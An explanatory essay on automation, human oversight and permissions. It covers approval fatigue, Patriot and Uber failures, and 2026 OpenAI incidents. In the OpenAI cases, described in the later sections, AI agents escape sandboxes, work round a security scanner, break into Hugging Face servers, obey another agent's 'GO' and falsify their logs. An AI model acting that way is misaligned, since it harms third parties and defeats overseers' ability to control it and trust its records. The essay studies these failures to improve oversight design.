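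Operators may also resist losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with the value of skill to the worker. Knowing that he can take over makes the job tolerable, and without that ability he is bored but still responsible. The operators in Lee and Moray's experiments also tended to keep manual control. Skill is therefore most at risk where operators must use the automation, or where working by hand has become too slow to keep up.

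Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that is impractical, they need a simulator, but a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Training should therefore teach general problem-solving strategies. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions do not cover. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training, even if employers bought them to save on staff.

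### What experiments show about failures

The best-known test of these ideas is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It found that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, compared this result to felled trees, which fall harder the taller they are.

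A system has a higher degree of automation (DOA) if it covers later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a system might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or operate the infusion pump.

Every experiment compared at least two degrees. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation (Kendall's tau), which shows how consistently a measure rises or falls with the degree of automation. They then averaged the correlations:

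| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported (p = 0.0005). The drawbacks are less certain, with p-values of 0.031 for performance after a breakdown and 0.049 for situation awareness. Both come from one-sided tests, which are designed to detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 and 0.10. The fall in workload wasn't significant even on the one-sided test.

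The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where the more automated version chose actions and the less automated one only supplied or analysed information. The correlations in these experiments were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This fits Endsley's point about passivity, since the person no longer has to decide anything. However, the −0.90 seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, because few measured performance after a breakdown.

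These results also apply to only half of the automation conundrum. The experiments compare systems that do more of the work with systems that do less, while Nina's program does the same work as before, but more reliably. Experimenters also usually make the automation fail several times in a session, since waiting for a rare failure would take too long. After the first failure, participants know that another may come. An operator facing the first failure in six months could well perform worse than they do.

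### Trained crews in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power plant. A computer system with four settings, from manual to highly automated, helped the crews follow operating procedures.

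With more automation, the operators did not get worse at handling failures, their workload did not change as predicted, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In another paper, they say that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, and they doubt that experiments can predict performance in complex ones.

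Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test, because a valve in the simulated plant stuck open but the computer system helping the crews did not itself break down or give bad advice. A better assistant may well help people deal with a stuck valve. The distinction is fair but less damaging than it sounds, because the stuck valve prevented the automated procedure from continuing. The crews therefore had to deal with a situation that the automation couldn't handle, which is a common way for automation to fail in practice.

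Their objection to the measure of awareness is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether it is open. The ratings may therefore have measured general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of what was happening.

Wickens and colleagues also noted that the study did not measure routine performance and included only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a real difference. They thought the operators' opinions deserved more weight because the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning's group responded to the concern about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios. The larger analysis had a good chance of detecting an effect on response time or performance, but found none.

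Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for trained crews. Even if the crews were unaffected, Bainbridge's argument could still hold, because licensed operators get the regular practice with faults that she recommended. They also work in teams, so when one person misses something, the others may not. Nina works alone and has never practised for a failure, so she is more like the students, and the evidence for the trade-off is strongest for operators like her.

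Adding a person to a capable system may not improve the result. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses a recent meta-analysis in which people working with AI did no better, on average, than the better of the two alone. The paper re-analyses all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic, because the experiments were designed with too little regard for human learning. If so, overseers may do better when they find out which of their decisions were wrong. Nina seldom finds out, since she only hears about a bad payment if a supplier complains.

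### Approval becomes a habit

Approval prompts should avoid some of these problems because the system stops and waits, so Nina doesn't have to watch a quiet screen or react in seconds. But she still has to think about each prompt before answering it, which is hard after a few thousand harmless ones.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported the largest direct test so far of whether people catch a dangerous action among routine prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. The testers used Claude Code and answered its requests for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

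Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers who saw the command early in the session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic tried on the same commands stopped far more of them than the testers did.

The drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if approval becomes a habit. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless the testers who saw it late were selected purely at random, those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

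Habit formed during the session also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers missed the command even when it came early. Some may have brought the habit from their own work. Others may have read the command without recognising the danger, and a slower pace or fewer prompts wouldn't have helped them.

Anthropic's figures from ordinary use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of individual prompts, but if only one prompt in 200 asks for something harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. An approval rate means little unless we know how many prompts deserved rejection, which is why the planted command was necessary. The testers rejected it more often than users reject ordinary prompts (13.6% compared with 3%), so at least some of them were reading.

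Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. They evidently do think about plans, which are rarer than prompts and easier to connect with what the user wants. Users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach, so this rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch. But the contrast with prompts suggests that people can still say no, which is why some designers now ask users to approve whole plans.

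Many users avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules broad enough to let Claude run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts. This is consistent with the growth of auto-approval among experienced users.

The planted-command study is limited because the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual, or more relaxed if they assumed that nobody would let a test do damage. A programmer whose own files are at risk might catch more than 13.6%.

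Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result in an announcement that it would replace most approval prompts with the automated check. A low score for human reviewers supported that decision. The result is hard to dismiss because the sample was large and the measure was simple, but an independent team should repeat the test with people working on their own code.

### How much harm gets through

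A system that makes fewer mistakes can still be as dangerous as before if its overseer catches fewer of them. Let *e* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the chance that the overseer catches a harmful action in time, and *L* the average loss from a harmful action that gets through. A harmful action gets through with probability 1 − *d*, so the chance that any given action is both harmful and missed is *e*(1 − *d*). Multiplying by the loss gives the expected harm that remains after oversight:

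$$\text{residual harm per action} = e\,(1-d)\,L$$

Suppose 5% of a new system's actions are harmful and its alert overseer catches 80% of them. After improvements, the rate of harmful actions falls to 1.2%, but by then the overseer catches only 13.6% of them. The table shows what happens over 10,000 actions and adds two other cases for comparison.

| Case | *e* | *d* | Harmful actions | Caught | Missed | Residual harm per action |
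|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system, alert overseer | 5% | 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 1.00% of *L* |
| Improved system, inattentive overseer | 1.2% | 13.6% | 120 | 16 | 104 | 1.04% of *L* |
| Improved system, alert overseer | 1.2% | 80% | 120 | 96 | 24 | 0.24% of *L* |
| Much better system, no overseer | 0.5% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.50% of *L* |

The improved system makes less than a quarter as many mistakes, yet residual harm stays at about 1% of *L*. If the overseer had stayed alert, that harm would have fallen by three quarters. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's study, but the other figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured both rates falling together in one real system.

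The formula also shows that decaying oversight can cancel only a limited amount of improvement, because *d* cannot fall below zero, where residual harm is *e* × *L*. In the example, oversight originally held residual harm to 1% of *L*. Once the system's own rate of harmful actions is below 1%, it does less harm unsupervised than the old system did with an alert overseer, as the last row shows.

By the same reasoning, when people catch few dangerous commands to begin with, their oversight can't get much worse. If the share testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, the share they missed would rise from 83% to 95%. A system that took 13% fewer harmful actions would offset that increase.

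However, the calculation is per action, and people give more work to systems they trust. If the improved system takes four times as many actions, total harm roughly quadruples, even though each action is no more dangerous. The loss may grow too if the system gets access to larger accounts or more important files. The formula also treats a caught action as harmless and ignores the time people waste on false alarms.

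### When it is reasonable to check less

Checking a reliable system less can be a rational choice rather than a failure. Nobody checks every sum on a pocket calculator, and an operator who spent all day doing so would be wasting time.

Suppose that opening an invoice costs £1 of Nina's time, that she catches 80% of the wrong payments she checks, and that a wrong payment costs the company £200. A check then saves *e* × *d* × *L* on average, which is £160 multiplied by the error rate. If the program gets 5% of payments wrong, each check saves £8, so she should check them all. If it gets 0.1% wrong, each check saves 16p, which is less than it costs. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 0.6%.

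This argument is sound if the error rate is known and constant, and the possible losses are limited. A company that has audited thousands of similar small payments could reasonably tell Nina to stop opening each one.

It fails if nobody knows the error rate. A record of 100 clean payments is too short to show that the rate is below the break-even point. Since Nina misses one error in five, she would need about 600 payments without a detected error to be reasonably confident of that.

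The error rate can also change. Suppose a software update raises it from 0.1% to 5%. If Nina has stopped checking, she may not find out until suppliers start to complain. If she still opens one invoice in 20, chosen at random, she will catch her first error after about 500 payments on average. By then about 25 payments will have been wrong, costing about £5,000. If she checked every payment, she would catch one after about 25 payments. Random checks are much better than none, but the company has to decide how much it can afford to lose before they reveal a problem.

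Sometimes errors become more common because people have stopped checking. If a dishonest supplier learns that nobody opens invoices under £1,000, it can send false ones for £950. The old error rate was measured when cheating was riskier, so it may no longer hold.

Large losses need separate treatment. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, checking a single payment of £2 million is worth £1,600. And if one mistake could bankrupt the company, the average loss is a poor guide, because the company won't survive to recover the loss through later savings. Nina should keep checking payments like these however good the program's record is.

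Deciding to check less is also different from drifting into it. If Nina carefully checks one invoice in 20, she catches only about 4% of wrong payments, which is worse than the testers' 13.6%. But this takes a twentieth of the time needed to check them all, it gives the company a usable estimate of the error rate, and her manager knows that 19 payments in 20 go out unchecked. If she clicks "accept" on every payment without reading, the company's records show that a person approved them all.

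## What goes wrong when a system acts beyond its competence or its authority

Suppose Nina now accepts every payment without reading it. One morning the program receives its first invoice in Japanese yen, for ¥150,000, and pays the supplier £150,000. A week later the payments account runs short. To pay another supplier on time, the program makes an error-free transfer from the payroll account, which the company has told it never to touch.

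The yen payment is a failure of competence, because the program was free to act in conditions it couldn't handle. The payroll transfer is a failure of authority, since the program was able to make it but wasn't authorised to. The difference matters when the manufacturer improves the program. A more capable program would have read the currency correctly, but it might also be better at getting into the payroll account.

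### What a clean record shows

A good record is evidence that a system is competent at familiar work. If a program has made 300 payments without an error, its operator can be 95% confident that it gets no more than about 1% of similar payments wrong.

The same record says much less about the payroll account. For most of those payments the program had no reason to go near it, so leaving it alone proved nothing. Suppose the ban gets in the way of finishing the job once in every 100 payments. The record then contains only about three real tests. If *p* is the chance that the program breaks the ban when doing so would help, the same calculation as before gives:

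$$(1-p)^{3} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.63$$

The program could therefore break the ban in up to 63% of such cases. Nina would need about 30,000 clean payments to lower that limit to 1%.

Failures of authority are also easier to miss. When Nina does check a payment, she looks at whether the right supplier got the right amount, and after the payroll transfer, it had. She also can't tell from a clean record whether the program left the account alone because of the ban or because it had no way in. If the program only lacked the password, it may use the account once it finds it.

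### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

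In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley calls its firing logic "brittle" in these conditions, meaning it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode, which kept the system's autonomy roughly in line with its ability.

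In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each shot, so Patriot crews switched the system to automatic. Patriot did not shoot down any friendly aircraft, though there were anecdotal reports of near misses. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with the system after the war that it became complacent. It then cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

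The Army's confidence in Patriot came from using it against missiles, but the danger was that it could confuse missiles with aircraft. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014) report in *Myths of Automation, Part 2* that tests going back to the 1980s had shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. The Army did not fix the problem or cover it in crews' training and procedures. Hawley had advised caution about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper.

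In the first shootdown, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, so neither the crew nor the machine exceeded its authority.

Commanders then wanted a second check before each shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. It couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit the F-18.

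The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He was paying attention and could have prevented the shot, but he did not realize that, with the commanders' extra safeguard in place, an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire.

Formally, people kept control throughout. An operator could halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight, and official policy required "positive human control" of such weapons. Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". The crews trusted the system, as the Army had taught them to, and according to Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, the Army actively discouraged them from questioning it. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thinks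 this was unfair and blames hindsight.

Hawley had predicted trouble, so he has some interest in this account. But according to SpaceNews, a Defense Science Board task force also concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as calling the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise". The task force also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with other sensors. Giving operators a larger role would have helped only if they had information that the machine lacked.

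Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the same task force called Patriot a "substantial success". Nine of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired on were ballistic missiles, which they successfully engaged. That is a good record against missiles, but estimating how often Patriot mistook friendly aircraft for missiles would also require knowing how many friendly aircraft flew past safely.

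After Patriot shot down an F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the particular shot. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too fast for such approval, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Within weeks, the military had gone from trusting Patriot too much to relying on it too little. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire at the troops.

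### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The system was driving, and an operator had been in the driver's seat for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

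The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but it kept changing its classification of her and could not predict her path. She was crossing about 110 metres from the nearest crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely.

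At the road's speed limit of 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 24 metres in 1.2. An alert driver who reacts in a second and a half and brakes hard needs roughly 60 metres to stop. The sensors therefore gave the system enough time to stop the car, but it did not correctly interpret what they had detected.

Uber allowed this system to drive at night on a stretch of public road where pedestrians were known to cross. KQED, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that the Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off. Perseverance's engineers, by contrast, kept the rover's separate emergency stop when they gave its navigation software more freedom.

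That left the operator as the main safeguard. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of test drivers in each car from two to one, according to Streetsblog USA. Tempe police concluded that the operator was watching a television show while supervising the car. Her behaviour shows that she relied on the car, but not whether she trusted it. She may have come to trust it after earlier drives without trouble, or she may just have been bored. Uber's belief is clearer, since it acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the drivers' job would be.

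The operator's inattention was the immediate failure of oversight, but Uber had set up the job so that one person's lapse could kill someone. The NTSB found that the test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the board asked federal regulators to review automated vehicles before companies test them on public roads. After the crash, Uber went back to using two drivers per car.

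### The model that posted to GitHub

A better driving system would probably have saved Herzberg, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which greater ability was part of the problem. OpenAI had designed an internal model to work alone for very long periods. The model had an excellent record on hard problems and had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

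In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It was instructed to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entrants were supposed to submit their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, and posted the results publicly.

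OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it. The harm was small, but review after publication can't make information secret again.

OpenAI's earlier models were less persistent. They did not find a way out of the sandbox and gave up on the public submission. Anyone who looked only at their record would have seen no posts in the wrong place and might have concluded that the models respected the limit.

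In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked round it. The model described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so it had evidently recognised the scanner as a barrier.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. The company discovered it because it had limited the model to a restricted group and was monitoring its use. It paused access, then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better on long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable.

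Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines for no good reason. The replay is useful evidence but not a hard test, because OpenAI had built the safeguards with these kinds of incident in mind.

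### The attack on Hugging Face

In that post, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention since it had restored access several weeks earlier. That claim covered only the redeployed model, which OpenAI was monitoring closely. The same day, its investigators connected other OpenAI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in came from evaluations where OpenAI had much weaker monitoring.

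OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to attack a particular piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without open internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents therefore had permission to attack the test software, but not anyone else's computers.

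From 8 July, agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

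OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response were still unaware of the board's existence |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were misusing an internal service | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
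| 4–5 July | The service failed, and responders found that its security had been broken | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping evaluations and investigated |

Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

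Over-trust played a different role here than it did with Patriot. OpenAI trusted the sandbox to contain the agents, so it did not need to trust them to behave well. It had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses. The company also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI also used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the comparison may be flattering.

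### Why the agents went out of scope

The agents' trouble was concentrated in tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), some of which were impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were from this unsolved group. A high score on the other 700 would have been weak evidence of what the agents would do when stuck.

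OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. The accounts overlap, since OpenAI also reports that most agents already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it because of how they had obtained it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

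Many agents recognised the limit they were crossing. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", and mistook that for permission, though only the people responsible for the system could widen its scope. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent's good conduct was therefore weak evidence that another would behave well, even when both ran on the same model.

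Some agents also tried to alter the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found successful but small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a serious problem for later review, which relies on accurate logs.

Their investigation was independent but limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. Their findings support OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved during the attack, but the researchers did not examine the missed warnings or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

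The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR, the research organisation where two of the investigators work, had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, not just OpenAI.

### What happened to trust and permissions

After the attack, OpenAI isolated the weights (stored parameters) of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, but some other research was slowly resuming under new controls.

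OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the burden of proof was the other way round, and the run continued even though responders had already linked it to the misuse.

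These responses were more selective than the Air Force's treatment of Patriot. When OpenAI restored access to the long-running model, it kept the model's ability to work alone for days but watched it more closely. The Air Force took back authority over every shot, including the missile engagements that Patriot handled well. A selective response is usually better if someone can tell which activities are dangerous. The Air Force may not have had time to find that out in the middle of a war, with two friendly aircraft lost.

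A pause also shows only that an organisation has reduced a system's freedom, not that it has lost trust in the system. OpenAI may have expected the new safeguards to work but still thought the possible harm too great to risk.

### Testing the 2013 chart

The chart from Bradshaw and colleagues explains Patriot and Tempe well. Both systems had more freedom than their abilities justified. The only complication is that each system needs a separate position on the chart for each function. Patriot in automatic mode belonged towards the top right for engaging ballistic missiles, but towards the top left for distinguishing them from friendly aircraft.

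The Hugging Face agents are harder to place on the chart. They were highly capable and OpenAI had given them little freedom outside their sandboxes, which puts them near the bottom right, in the corner for under-reliance. But the freedom they took would put them at the top. The chart has only one vertical axis, so it can't show the difference between the freedom people grant a system and the freedom it takes.

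There was less need to show this gap in 2013. Bradshaw and colleagues say that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines, and a Mars rover could not overrule the engineers who restricted it. But if a system can get past the barriers that enforce its limits, greater ability can move it up the chart as well as to the right, while its owners may think they are still keeping it at the bottom.

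A simple formula shows why this can make a more capable system more dangerous. Let *q* be the chance that a system tries to exceed its scope during a task, *s* the chance that it succeeds, and *L* the average loss when it does:

$$\text{expected harm per task} = q\,s\,L$$

Suppose an old version of Nina's program tries to get into the payroll account in 1% of tasks and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, so it gets in once every 10,000 tasks. A new version tries half as often but succeeds half the time, so it gets in 25 times per 10,000. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the program now respects its limits twice as well, although the expected harm is 25 times greater. If the new version can also move larger sums, *L* rises too.

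The figures are invented. Greater ability does not always raise the total, because training or better instructions can reduce *q* by more than *s* increases. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. But a company can't assume that *q* will fall just because the system gets better at its job.

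### Is staying in scope part of capability?

A defender of the chart could reply that these agents were less capable than they looked. "Post the improvement only to Slack" is a single task, and a model that posts it on GitHub has failed at that task, however good the improvement is. On this view, self-sufficiency includes keeping to the limits, so the chart correctly classifies the agents' freedom as over-trust.

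Some failures of authority are failures of memory or understanding, which greater competence can fix. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept the long-running model within bounds for longer. The GitHub posting may have been partly such a failure, since the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. The agent that accepted another agent's "GO" was also bad at judging who could give it permission.

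But the reply doesn't fit the agents that identified the limit and crossed it anyway. An agent that writes that an attack is probably unauthorised and then helps carry it out has not forgotten the rule. More skill at attacking software would have made it more dangerous. Integrity, meaning keeping to limits that the truster accepts, should therefore be treated separately from ability.

People can define capability widely enough to include both finishing tasks and keeping to limits, and then the disagreement is mostly about words. The wide definition becomes harmful when a company measures only how often the system finishes its tasks and treats the result as evidence that it will keep to its limits. The company also needs to know how often the system stays within a limit when breaking it would help finish the task.

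## Deciding what a system may do without asking

After the payroll transfer, Nina's company would do better to set a separate rule for each kind of action than to make the program ask about everything again. If it asked about everything, Nina would be back to forty prompts a day and would soon accept most of them unread. The program can read invoices without asking, because reading them harms nobody. It can also pay the rent to the usual account, but it should ask before paying a supplier for the first time, and it should have no access to the payroll account.

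Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how much freedom an agent has without changing its abilities or surroundings. For example, a developer could let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised all day, but make one with many tools ask before each step. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorises it.

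### When a prompt is worth its cost

As in the formula for residual harm, *e* is the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *L* the loss if nobody does. Let *c* be the cost of the review. Without a prompt, the expected loss is *eL*. With one, the company pays *c* and still loses *e*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. The prompt is worth having when the second total is smaller:

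$$c + e(1-d)L < eL \quad\Rightarrow\quad edL > c$$

Suppose 1% of a system's proposed actions are wrong (*e*), a reviewer catches 50% of those (*d*), and each review costs $2 (*c*). If a wrong action would lose $200, asking for approval prevents $1 of losses on average, which is less than the review costs. If it would lose $10,000, asking prevents $50 of losses on average and is worth the cost. The break-even loss is *c*/(*ed*), or $400.

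*L* is the loss that remains after any repair, so it is higher when nobody can undo the action. If a bank will return a misdirected $10,000 for a $50 fee, *L* is $50 and the prompt saves only 25 cents. If the money cannot be recovered, *L* is $10,000. A designer can therefore sometimes replace a prompt with a way to undo the action, such as a one-hour delay on outgoing payments. The delay helps only if somebody notices the error within the hour.

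Extra prompts also lower *d*. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, of which ten could each lose $10,000 and ninety could each lose $200. If it asks only about the ten, the prompts save $500 a day and cost $20. If it asks about all 100 and the reviewer's attention falls until *d* is 10%, the prompts save $118 and cost $200. The saving on the ten large actions alone drops from $500 to $100. A designer who applies the rule to one action at a time, with *d* fixed, will miss this effect.

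The rule leaves out the loss from rejecting good actions by mistake. Designers also rarely know *e*, and can measure *d* only by planting errors. They can still use the rule to rank actions, because a loss fifty times larger usually outweighs a moderate mistake in either estimate.

### Fixed limits on resources

A fixed limit might be a spending cap, a list of folders an agent may open, or an account it has no password for. A person sets the limit before work starts and revises it when the work changes. The limit needs no attention in between, but it blocks some legitimate work, such as paying a $1,100 invoice under a $1,000 cap.

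A limit that exists only as an instruction may fail completely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call before passing it on, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's obedience. To enforce a rule against deletion, the program must know which tools delete things, so an AI model classifies them from their descriptions. On 100 unfamiliar tools, the model matched human judges on the main type of action for 90% and on the full set of action types for 69%. Yan chose to include ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary ones may be easier to classify. But a tool with a misleading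 description could still get past the program.

Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. A cap of $1,000 per payment doesn't prevent twelve payments of $900 to the same supplier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A cap on the daily total solves this for money, but the flow of information is harder to control. A company may want an agent to read the customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to anyone.

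### Approving a whole plan

Under plan approval, a person reads the agent's plan before work starts and can correct or reject it. Once the plan is approved, the agent carries out the steps without asking about each one. Reading a plan takes longer than answering one permission prompt but much less time than answering fifty. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts, so they probably give plans more thought.

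*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have independently moved beyond accept-or-reject prompts. The newer methods it lists include plan review, flags on irreversible actions, and ways to redirect an agent during a task. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask for confirmation or return control to a person, who can change the details of an action before it runs.

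A plan can't cover what the agent has not yet encountered. "Pay the outstanding invoices" can look harmless when the operator approves it, but the account can later run short and the agent can find another source of money. The agent should therefore ask again before using any account or tool, or paying any recipient, that the plan did not name.

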